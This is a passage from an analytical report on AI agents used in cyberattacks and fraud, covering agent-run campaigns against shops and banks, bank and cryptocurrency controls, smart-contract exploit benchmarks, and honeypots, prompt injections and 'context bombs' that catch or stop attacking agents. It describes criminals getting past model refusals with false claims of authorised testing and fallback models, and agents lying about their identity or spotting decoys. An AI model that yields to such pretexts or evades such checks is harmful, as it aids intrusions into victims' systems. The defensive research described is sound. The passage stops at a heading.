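Records from the NorForge campaign suggest that the hacker used a model other than Claude, although news reports connected Claude with the campaign. The label of one component combines Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fagerland infers that the hacker ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the inexpensive model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. If he is right, Claude may never have received the hacker's instructions, so its refusals could not have stopped the attacks.

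In August 2026, an attacker who targeted PaperCut, a program for managing printers, also used one company's coding tool with another company's model. The security company GreyNoise found that the tool was OpenAI's Codex and the model was from DeepSeek. The name of a coding tool is therefore poor evidence of which company's model carried out an attack, or of whether that company could have blocked it.

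### What counted as a breach

The agents aimed to run code on each site's server and install a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder return and send more commands. Fagerland believes the hacker wanted lasting access to the shops and their payment systems for possible later use. In the furniture wholesaler's case, the equivalent stage would be taking over the file server, before the intruder reached the accounts department.

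The companies that answered Reuters described limited damage. The household appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site that contained only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that they had reached sensitive data. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed that the agents had got in, and the other victims Reuters contacted did not reply. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken, if any.

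Companies have reasons to play down a break-in, but the count of more than 100 could also be too high. The evidence came largely from records of the agents' own work. Such records need checking because agents can make things up, as Claude did when it invented credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign. The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions. If only half were real, the success rate would be about 4% and each real intrusion would have cost $100.

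Access to a minor website can still lead to serious harm. An intruder may find a reused password there, as in the wholesaler's case, or copy the card details that customers type into a shop's payment page. Another hacker whom Fagerland observed stole a large collection of card data. Companies can limit the damage by keeping product support sites separate from payment systems and by taking old control panels off the public internet. In Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, Fagerland advises companies to run similar agents against their own websites so that they find such openings first.

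### Stolen credentials, deception and the operator's skill

The known entry points in the four campaigns were flaws in websites and other software, but agents can also make attacks that use stolen credentials or deception more productive. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of their intrusions began with credentials. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for access keys that developers had left inside. In another attack, the criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

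The agents then helped these criminals make use of what they found. After a break-in at a software supplier, the intruders took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 of its business customers, and agents did nearly all the work. An intruder with thousands of credentials has to find out where each one works and which data is worth taking, which agents can do quickly but a person would find tedious. Companies can reduce the harm by making tokens expire quickly, limiting their permissions, and cancelling all of them after a break-in.

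Russian-speaking spies used agents mainly to support deception. The agents registered web domains, set up phishing sites, sent emails and monitored the results, while a person stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. The main method was device code phishing, in which the attacker persuades someone to approve a login for the attacker's device on the genuine site. A passkey may not prevent this, because the victim is logging in at the right address. Organisations that don't need device code logins can turn them off.

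The spies took email from at least eight organisations. Anthropic doesn't report how many people received the messages, so the campaign's success rate can't be compared with those in the phishing trials. But the campaign shows that agents can run most of a phishing operation against real targets, including the routine work that researchers do in trials.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, and that people of every kind now use the methods it had seen in GTG-1002. Some of its examples support this less well than others. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company. The group set up agents to search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory,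 the group confirmed several zero-days in a security product. Designing such a system takes considerable knowledge, even if the agents do most of the searching.

Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show what a typical criminal achieves with an agent. The OALABS attacker is better evidence of how little an operator may need to know, because the researchers could read his instructions and see what Claude added. He needed someone else's agent, a false claim of permission and companies that had not fixed known flaws. Turning the stolen data into money was harder, and the records don't show that he ever did.

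## Access to money: bank accounts and cryptocurrency

An intruder who gets into a bank account can read the information in it straight away. Taking money is harder, because the bank checks payments as well as logins, and the money has to arrive somewhere the thief can use it. Stealing cryptocurrency involves fewer of these obstacles.

### From a login to a payment

Suppose an intruder has stolen the online banking password of the furniture wholesaler's accountant and wants to send himself $80,000. The bank recognises the computers and phones she normally uses, so it may run another check if he logs in from an unfamiliar one. When he adds himself as a payee, the bank may send the amount and recipient to an app on her phone and wait for her approval. Many business accounts also require a second employee to release a large payment.

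If the intruder gets that far, a payment limit reduces what he can take. Mexico has introduced a limit that customers set themselves, called the User Transactional Amount. Baufest's *Digital banking facing the new wave of cyber threats*, a technology company's page on bank security, rightly points out that this limits fraud but doesn't prevent it. With a limit of $5,000 a day, the intruder would need 16 days to take $80,000, and the accountant would have to overlook a payment each day.

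Banks also use fraud scoring. A program compares each payment with the customer's habits, such as the usual amounts and recipients, and estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. The bank can then let the payment through, delay it while someone phones the customer, or refuse it. A bank can't stop every payment that looks odd, because it would block too many honest ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of a bank's million daily payments is fraudulent. A program that caught 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the honest payments would stop 90 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments a day.

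Some criminals avoid these checks by working through the customer's own computer. Elastic Security Labs found one such operation in Mexico in June 2026. Its tools let the operators watch a victim's banking session, cover the screen with messages that support a fraudulent phone call, and install remote-control software. A language model seems to have written most of the tools, but they were for people to use during the fraud. Chimino's *BlackStink 2025 campaign* describes criminals who used a malicious browser extension to make transfers from Latin American banks look like the customers' own activity, though the banks still noticed a surge in unusual transactions.

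The thief also needs a receiving account. Banks ask for identity documents before opening one, so thieves often use mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts. Mexico News Daily's *Hackers that stole hundreds of millions of pesos taken down in Guanajuato* describes a gang that allegedly got into banks' connections to SPEI, Mexico's system for transfers between banks. The gang, which had no AI agents, moved money into other people's accounts and paid the holders commissions. Intel 471's *Follow the Money* (2026) reports that criminals now sell forged documents together with mules who will complete a bank's identity checks.

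Even then, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money and send it back. This works only while the money is still there, so the victim may not get it back if the request is delayed by a few hours.

Together these controls can make a large number of stolen logins worth little. Suppose a thief gets into 100 accounts holding $10,000 each and manages to send one payment of $2,000 from 20 of them. Banks freeze half of the resulting $40,000, and the mules keep 30% of the rest. The thief ends up with $14,000 of the $1 million in the accounts. Agents could raise the number of accounts from 100 to 10,000 fairly cheaply, but the thief would then need far more mules, because agents can't withdraw cash from a machine themselves.

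### CyberCartel's 400 targets

The largest claim about agents and bank accounts comes from Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its *CARLIY0S*, published in October 2026, describes a criminal group called CyberCartel that used several AI models to attack Latin American financial institutions. The group seems to have been active since at least 2012. It had previously worked mostly by hand and with fixed scripts, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, a detailed Turkish summary.

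The group's system of agents is called CARLIY0S. One agent, running on xAI's Grok, gathered information about targets, according to SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*. Four agents running on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model coordinated the operation. The criminals presented the work as academic research, authorised testing or an internal security review, much as the GTG-1002 operators had done. If Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Moonshot AI's Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code the group had already prepared.

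This last option makes it harder to judge how much the agents contributed. A refusal could slow the group without stopping it, and some attacks may have depended on old code that would have worked without AI.

Straiker's headline figure of more than 400 institutions counts targets. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* nevertheless states in its headline that passwords and details were stolen from over 400 institutions. Business Today correctly warns against reading the figure that way. The published accounts support much less about what happened after the targeting:

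| Stage | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Institutions targeted | more than 400 |
| Institutions breached | none given |
| Customers' bank accounts entered | "some", with little human involvement |
| Money taken | none given |

The best evidence that the group obtained real data is a copy of its database, which Straiker found on 24 September. Its 4,493 records included passwords, 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. The database also contained 11 access keys and 32 cryptographic keys belonging to one financial technology company. Straiker counted more than 200 recorded flaws in the targets' websites and other systems, some previously undocumented, and six backdoors, which are hidden ways for an intruder to return.

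An account number alone doesn't let a thief take money, since people give theirs out to get paid. The passwords and keys are more serious, but a thief could use them only if they were valid, and someone with a password for a bank's website would still have to pass the bank's checks on payments. The database also can't show how many institutions the group entered, because one breach can supply thousands of records.

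The findings have some support from outside Straiker. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* first reported them, and its journalists examined records of sensitive data stolen from one institution. Those records support the claim that at least one data theft took place, but they can't easily show whether an agent or a person took the data. Straiker hasn't named the banks, so nobody else can ask them. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) concludes that the damage and the accusations against the people involved need independent corroboration.

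Anthropic investigated and cancelled a credential that the group had used to reach Claude, which is good evidence that the group used the model. SBS News, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and other developers said they had blocked the hackers immediately, but Infobae describes xAI as still examining the activity after Straiker's warning. Neither outlet reports that Anthropic or xAI confirmed how many banks the group entered or whether it took any money.

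Other security companies have seen agents used against the same kind of target. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns in which agents attacked governments and financial organisations in Latin America, from gaining initial access to copying data out. Unit 42 links AI to a campaign against Brazil's financial sector that used job-themed phishing and remote-control malware. These findings make Straiker's general account more believable, but they describe stolen data and access to systems, which a criminal still has to turn into money.

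### South Korean banks and stolen customer data

A thief can avoid payment controls by selling customers' data instead of moving their money. From late September 2026, at least nine South Korean banks disclosed attacks or were reported as targets in local news, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Shinhan Bank said the attackers obtained personal information about some 25,000 customers, and Kookmin Bank reported 119 customers affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports another breach, at Yegaram Savings Bank, that affected 40,000 people.

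The American security company CrowdStrike traced several of the intrusions to one hacker, probably a Chinese speaker. He used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to security-testing tools. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. He also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code.

The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) identifies the known entry points as one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. Such services are separate from the payment system and may have weaker protection, but they hold valuable personal data. The hacker also asked an AI model where people sell stolen Korean data, which suggests that he planned to sell what he took. CrowdStrike hasn't established how much he took or how many organisations he entered.

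Stolen data can still lead to lost savings. On 6 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers of the affected companies to look out for phishing and loan scams. A caller who knows about someone's recent loan application can sound like the bank. If the customer then sends the thief money from her own phone, she passes the device check and approves the transfer herself.

Earlier official warnings were about flaws in banks' own software. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks on 7 April 2026 to discuss Claude Mythos, according to XPR Media's press release *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified at the Heart of Banking’s AI*. PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a group of Asia-Pacific central banks raised concerns about the model later that month,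 after similar warnings in Europe, Britain and the United States. These warnings were about what Mythos might make possible and aren't evidence that an agent had already robbed a bank.

Neither the Latin American nor the South Korean case includes a confirmed theft of money carried out mostly by an AI agent. Such a theft could have happened without becoming public, because banks don't always publicise fraud and investigators may not recognise an agent's involvement.

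### Transfers that nobody can call back

A blockchain is a public record of transfers, kept by many computers. To move cryptocurrency, the owner signs the transfer with a private key, which is a long secret number. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough, then add the transfer to the record. They don't check whether the signer is the owner, the device is familiar or the amount is unusual.

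A thief stealing cryptocurrency doesn't need a money mule to receive it, because anyone can create a new address in seconds without showing an identity document. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, the victim usually can't reverse it.

Some companies that issue dollar-linked coins can freeze them, and a cryptocurrency exchange may hold stolen coins when the thief tries to sell them for ordinary money. Transfers are also recorded publicly, so anyone can watch the coins move. But these controls work after the theft, whereas a bank would often have stopped the payment before it went through. Intel 471 mentions a state-backed group that stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single theft, which shows how much one attack can take when no bank has to approve the transfer.

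Some cryptocurrency is better protected. Many people keep theirs with an exchange, which holds the private keys for them and can require a second login step or delay withdrawals to a new address. Programs can also use an exchange through access keys, which the owner can often restrict to trading, with no withdrawals. CloudSEK examined an agent-assisted operation from July 2026 whose operator held working keys for several exchanges and other cryptocurrency services. He had obtained most of his stolen material from a database that a phishing network had left open. He also made money without entering anyone's account, by installing a program on hijacked computers that used their processing power to earn him cryptocurrency.

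BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that the OALABS attacker tried to steal about $4 million of cryptocurrency and failed, but it doesn't explain why. According to HEAL Security, he asked Claude to help crack the password of a stolen wallet. If both accounts describe the same attempt, he may have failed because he couldn't crack the password. Wallet software normally encrypts the private key with the owner's password, so a thief who copies the wallet file can't use it without that password.

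An agent can't break good encryption by reasoning. A random password of 12 characters, drawn from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take around 17 billion years. At that rate, trying the billion most common passwords would take less than 17 minutes. The agent could improve its chances by collecting the owner's other passwords and guessing variations on them, but its success would depend mostly on how careless the owner had been.

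BGR also reports that in one case the attacker couldn't get Claude to help him steal data from the online accounts of an individual and that person's family. He claimed to be an authorised tester, but Claude refused because real security tests don't target private people in this way.

### Contracts that hold money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to its code. People use smart contracts to lend and trade without a bank. If a programmer forgets to restrict who can withdraw, or gets a calculation wrong, a stranger may be able to make the contract pay out money it shouldn't.

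These programs suit an automated attacker well. The code is often public, and so is the amount of money each contract holds, so an agent can look for the richest targets. It can copy the blockchain onto its own machine and practise there without alerting anyone. The agent can see that an attack works when its balance rises, and the same attack may then work on the real blockchain in a single transaction. A flaw in a smart contract can lead directly to the money, so the agent may not need to deceive an employee or cross into a second network. In the wholesaler's case, the flaw in the file server was only the first step towards the money.

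In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested whether AI agents could steal cryptocurrency from smart contracts. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets the contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain from before the theft, and has an hour to finish with more coins than it started with. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts, or 51%, taking a simulated $550.1 million.

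Most of that total is weak evidence of what agents could steal today, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the original thefts. The researchers separately tested contracts attacked after the training data ended, from which Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took a simulated $4.6 million. The researchers also calculated that the best models' simulated takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. That rate depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held, so I put more weight on the number of contracts the agents could exploit.

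To look for unknown flaws, the researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 simulated copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no reported problems. Each model found two zero-days, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so it would have made a profit of only $218. A real attacker took about $1,000 through one of the two flaws four days after the agent found it, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

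The margin is thin because the agent had to search about 1,425 contracts for each success, at a cost of $1,738. If the model cost half as much to run, with the same results, the profit would rise from $218 to nearly $2,000. A thief could also skip contracts that hold little money, although other people have probably searched the valuable ones more thoroughly.

OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released a second benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It contains about 120 serious flaws from 40 professional reviews of smart contracts, and agents have to find them, fix them or, for a smaller selection, exploit them on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% at exploiting flaws, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one, whereas an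 agent trying to empty a contract can see from the balance whether it has finished.

Many of those reviews were public before the models' release, so the models may have seen the answers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) avoided this problem by using 22 real attacks that happened after the models came out. Agents identified up to 65% of the flaws but never carried out a complete theft. In SCONE-bench, by contrast, agents succeeded on recent contracts. Differences in the contracts and the agents' tools may explain some of the gap. All these results come from models that are now well behind the best.

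Developers can give a smart contract some of the protections of a bank account, such as a withdrawal limit, a delay on large payments or a way to pause the contract in an emergency. They can also have an AI agent attack a copy of the contract before anyone puts money into the real one. At SCONE-bench's prices, each attempt would cost little more than a dollar.

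## Honeypots: decoy systems that record AI attackers

Employees don't use a honeypot for their work, so an intruder can't blend in with them as the furniture wholesaler's intruder did. The honeypot's owner can therefore treat every visit as suspect and study it. Security specialists have used honeypots since at least the 1980s to learn who attacks exposed systems and how.

A honeypot records only the attackers who connect to it. The GTG-1002 spies chose about 30 organisations, and a decoy run by any other organisation would not have recorded them. A decoy server also can't record a caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password. Decoys on the open internet therefore mostly record attackers who will take any target they can find. Robert Bridges and colleagues add in *SoK* (a review of honeypot research, not the phishing review of the same name) that these attackers are mostly unsophisticated.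 A company can also put a decoy inside its own network, where it may catch an intruder who chose that company deliberately.

### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

The best-known attempt to count AI attackers began in 2024 at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes decoy servers at ten internet addresses in several countries. The servers looked badly protected and appeared in search engines that hackers use, and some had names that suggested government or defence work.

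The researchers hid prompt injections in the servers' welcome message, files and replies to commands. Each contained a request that a visitor could follow only by understanding a sentence. An ordinary attack script would ignore the request, but a language model would tend to follow it. A person might follow it too, so the researchers also timed the replies. In their own trials, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Scripts are also fast, so speed alone doesn't identify an agent. The researchers therefore call a visitor a "potential" agent if it follows the hidden request, and a "confirmed" one if it also replies quickly.

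In about three months the servers logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or roughly one potential agent per million attempts. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since that visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands.

When agents are this rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 10,000 would raise about 813 false alarms in this traffic. If the eight agents were all real and the test caught every one, only 8 of the 821 alarms, or about 1%, would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one ordinary attempt in a million.

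Palisade's test raised only eight alarms in total, so even if all eight were false, it would have been wrong only about once in a million attempts. But an error rate that low would be enough to produce all eight alarms, so the count can't rule out that there were no AI agents at all.

The count could also be too low, since some agents may have ignored the hidden requests. If only one agent in ten followed them, about 80 agents would have visited, which is still only one attempt in 100,000. If agents had made 1% of the attempts, the test would have detected only about one in 10,000 of them. I am therefore much more confident that agents were rare among these visitors than that there were eight of them.

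However, a single script may try thousands of passwords on the same server, and each try counts as a separate attempt. The project's later figures include one address that made 156,368 attempts. Agents may therefore have been a larger share of the attackers than of the attempts.

By December 2025, the latest date covered on its website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. Eight of them appeared in the first 8.1 million attempts, which the original paper covered, and six in the roughly 8.5 million that followed. Potential agents therefore did not become more frequent, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

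These figures are weak evidence about 2026 because they end before most of the year's known campaigns. The decoys also attract password guessing, which a script can do for almost nothing. An attacker has more reason to pay for a language model when each target needs separate investigation, as the online shops in the NorForge case did. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers* acknowledges that more advanced agents may go after valuable targets and ignore ordinary decoys.

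### An attacker's instructions

Symantec, a security company, built a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service, a newer kind of target. Criminals look for these services so they can run their agents on someone else's model without paying or risking a ban. In summer 2026, the decoy received an attack agent's complete instructions, apparently because the agent was trying to use the decoy as its model.

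Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the instructions let the model take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They came with about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into websites, stealing credentials and databases, and controlling hijacked machines. They also told the model to treat stealing credentials as normal software development.

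This is unusually direct evidence of what an operator wanted. Symantec could read the operator's instructions, whereas Sysdig had to infer from commands alone that a model was choosing them. But the decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so we can't tell how well the agent would have carried out the instructions. The 127,000 requests the decoy received also don't show how common such agents are. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers sent the requests or how many victims the agent had.

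### Identifying the model

Investigators of real intrusions have often struggled to tell which model an attacker used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services built to collect evidence of the model's identity. Each service offers something an intruder would want, such as login keys. To get it, the intruder must complete steps that look like ordinary office procedure, including naming the model it runs on and writing notes to justify a change.

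In the first step, agents gave a false name in 32% of runs, usually that of a model no longer in service. The researchers therefore made a list of common false names and accepted the first plausible name that was not on it. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs.

The notes provide a second clue to a visitor's identity because models choose different words and include different details. The researchers compared each visitor's writing with samples from 15 models. Writing alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the service and the test, while guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. When the researchers went by the name the agent gave, and used its writing only if it gave no believable name, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

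Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Harnesses differ, for example, in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they hide passwords from the model. The researchers used such differences to correctly identify which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Knowing both the harness and the model would have helped in the NorForge case, where the coding tool and the model probably came from different companies.

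An attacker can weaken the method by telling the agent to give a false name. When the researchers did this with six models, the models gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Writing alone still identified the right model 77% of the time, which is higher than in the main test partly because there were fewer models and only one task. Accuracy recovered to 79% when the researchers believed a name only if they had writing samples for that model. However, all the false names in the test belonged to models without samples, and an attacker could defeat this correction by choosing the name of a model with samples.

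Pasquini and colleagues recorded real attacks in a small trial on the open internet. In one, the visiting agent identified its model as DeepSeek-V4.1 and its harness as DeepSeek's own. This is a useful lead, but the researchers hadn't included either in their tests and had no writing samples from the model to check it against. They don't report how many agents visited, so the trial doesn't change Palisade's estimate of how common such agents are.

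### Moving attackers into a decoy

A decoy can also protect a real system by keeping an attacker away from it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, tested this with web applications from CVE-Bench, the benchmark of critical flaws. Hints in each application led to a fake computer, which a small language model invented as the AI agent explored it. When the agent opened a folder, the model made up files for it, and a separate program kept a record so that later answers would agree with earlier ones.

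Four models attacked 15 applications, with three attempts at each, making 60 combinations of model and application.

| Defence | Combinations in which an agent exploited the real application |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed decoys from earlier research | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, the free honeypot software that Palisade adapted | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write replies | 13 of 60 |
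| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The fixed decoys made no difference to the total. Agents ignored some because they were unrelated to the attack in progress, and abandoned others after one or two checks. AgentSnare kept supplying new material that fitted what the agent was doing, and agents spent about half their actions on it. Of the agents' 724 claims of success, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy.

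The real applications were still vulnerable and reachable, so AgentSnare depended on the agents preferring the decoy, and a different agent might not. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that relies less on this preference. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's code, predicted where an attacker would try to get in, and planned decoy pages and fake credentials. A program then monitored visitors. Once a visitor used a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

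One of the two attackers was ARTEX, the program used against the South Korean banks. For ARTEX, the researchers also counted the exploits that worked on the copy.

| Attacker and tasks | Real applications compromised without decoys | With decoys | Exploited only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
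| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The 20 new tasks are the best test because the researchers had developed the method on the other 40. Nine of those 40 also had no valid run for ARTEX with decoys. On the new tasks, ARTEX broke in almost as often as before, but it broke into the copy. A criminal would be left with worthless data and might not know that anyone had noticed. Across all the trials with decoys, including those of a more elaborate version of the method, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Five of those reports also correctly identified another item as a decoy.

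Planning the decoys cost a little over $2 per application, and the program usually identified ARTEX within about half a minute. The program never sent a harmless visitor to the copy, but the only harmless visitor in the trial was a simple program that followed links. Real customers also log in, upload files and make odd mistakes. If the system had mistaken a customer for an attacker, it would have left them on the copy indefinitely.

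Roh and colleagues also gave each attacker its own entrance to the application, which made a returning attacker easy to recognise. On the internet, an intruder could come back from another address and not be recognised. The researchers didn't compare the copy with simply blocking the attacker either, so the trial doesn't show how much the deception itself adds.

### Credentials that nobody should use

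A company can get some of the same benefit without building a fake computer by planting a false credential and raising an alarm when anyone tries to use it. If the administrator's password in the wholesaler's maintenance script had been a decoy, it would have opened nothing, and the owner would have learned that someone was reading files on the server when the intruder tried it. Honest employees have no reason to use a planted credential, so this method should largely avoid the problem of the 813 false alarms.

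Honeypots work particularly well against AI attackers. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents tried credentials almost wherever they found them, so a planted credential might have exposed them sooner. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a study by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3's chief executive calls well-placed deception the cheapest way to catch AI hackers, but warns that capable attackers may recognise it.

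An alarm is useful only if someone responds in time, and agents can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. Tracebit, which sells planted credentials, tried adding a "context bomb", a short text that interrupts an attack by triggering the attacking model's safety training. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes 152 runs by agents using five models on an imitation of a company's cloud systems. The agents completed at least one route of attack in 91% of runs without the text and in 15% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without it and in none with it. The planted credentials raised an alert in all cases.

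Both sets of figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Tracebit hasn't tested models whose users have removed the safety training. A context bomb may do nothing to such a model, but the alarm on the credential would still work, because it goes off no matter who or what uses the credential.

### Striking back

Some researchers have also used decoys to counterattack. Mantis, which Pasquini and two colleagues presented in 2024, hid instructions in a decoy's replies. These instructions could make an attacking agent sabotage its own attack or, in a more aggressive mode, compromise the machine it was running on.

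A newer project gets the same result without giving the agent instructions. The security company NebuSec built decoys containing files that are dangerous to open, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落*, a Japanese account of NebuSec's November 2026 report. In 33 of 36 test runs, NebuSec gained full control of the environment ARTEX was running in. Some agents noticed a suspicious file but continued, and some reported the takeover of their own system as a flaw in the target. NebuSec later put its decoys on the internet and confirmed five sessions in which it ran code, with limited rights, on a visiting attack program's system.

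Running code on a stranger's computer without permission is itself unauthorised access, and it may be illegal even if that computer attacked first. The computer may also belong to another victim. The OALABS attacker worked from a server he had broken into, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a Modal customer's container. A counterattack would have hit the server's owner or the Modal customer. Pasquini and colleagues now say that such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as "hack-back". Planted text that only persuades an agent to stop seems easier to justify, since it changes nothing on anyone else's machine.

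### Agents that recognise decoys

Hidden instructions of the kind Palisade used seem to be losing their effect. NebuSec's direct instructions to ARTEX failed all eight times. Pasquini and colleagues tested a published prompt injection that asked agents to name their model. In 30 runs with five recent models, no agent gave the true name. Every agent whose record the researchers analysed recognised the prompt injection, and more than half of those agents then concluded that the machine was a honeypot. When the same information was requested as part of normal procedure, agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 runs.

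The agents still responded to the injected request, but with blank or false answers. Those answers might be enough to show that a language model was present, which is all Palisade needed to know. Tracebit's results show that injected text can still stop many agents. This may be because a context bomb only has to make the agent unwilling to continue, even if the agent doesn't believe or obey it.

Some attack agents now look for decoys. One agent, Rouxii, identified freely available honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included advice on recognising them, and in 19% without that advice. Decoys made for a particular company should be harder to recognise than software that anyone can download and study. AgentSnare kept Rouxii out of all 15 real applications, but this is weak evidence because Rouxii broke into only three of them when they had no defence.

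Attackers and model developers can learn from every published trap, so a defence that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. Pasquini's group has tried to keep up by having Claude Opus 5 design new decoys, test them on attacking agents, and ask the agents what had made them suspicious.

An AI agent that suspects decoys may be less dangerous than one that trusts everything it finds, because it has to spend time and money checking each system. If it avoids everything that might be a decoy, it will also sometimes leave a real, vulnerable machine alone.

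## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve successful and attempted intrusions in which an agent did much of the work. "Safeguards" are the cyber classifiers and other protections that a developer normally puts on its model. "None reported" means only that no published account mentions any deception.

| Case | First way in | Part played by credentials | Deception of people | Human direction | Safeguards | What ended it |
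|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 spies, 2025 | Server-side request forgery, in one example | Spread inside networks | None reported | Chose targets, approved each stage | On, but misled | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| OALABS attacker, 14 companies, 2026 | Flaws in internet-facing systems | Collected after entry | None reported | Named targets, gave vague orders | On, with about ten blocks | A hijacked server's owner found him |
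| Marimo notebook, May 2026 | Known flaw giving strangers a command line | Led from notebook to database | None reported | Unclear | Unknown | Nothing reported |
| Claude tests, three organisations, 2026 | Weak passwords, missing login checks, SQL injection | Entry and higher privileges | None reported | People set the exercise, not the target | Classifiers off | A dead server, the agent's own decision, a token limit |
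| Mythos 5's PyPI package, 2026 | Malicious package that scanners ran | Opened a security company's database | Misleading package name | People set the exercise, not the target | Classifiers off | PyPI removed the package, and the session timed out |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Leaked user tokens, then template injection | Uploads, then spread to clusters | None reported | People set the test, not the target | Off or reduced | Hugging Face cut off access |
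| Open-source project, July 2026 | Deception, which failed | Tried to steal a developer's login | Invented identities | People set the exercise, not the target | Classifiers off | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal |
| ShinyHunters-linked criminals, 2026 | Mostly stolen or exposed credentials | Entry and spread | Unclear | People led, agents did much of the collecting | On | Anthropic detected the misuse |
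| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | Device code phishing | Approved logins opened mailboxes | Phishing emails | Adjusted the instructions | On | Anthropic detected the misuse |
| CyberCartel, 2026 | Unclear, though the group recorded website flaws | Stolen passwords and keys, use unclear | None reported | Criminals built and ran the system | On, with other models as a fallback | Anthropic cancelled one access credential |
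| South Korean banks, autumn 2026 | Loan and staff services, flaw unpublished | Unclear | None reported | One hacker, closeness unclear | Unknown | Nothing reported |
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | Flaws in websites | Unclear | None reported | Under 100 characters of instructions | Unknown | Nothing reported |

### What each attack needed

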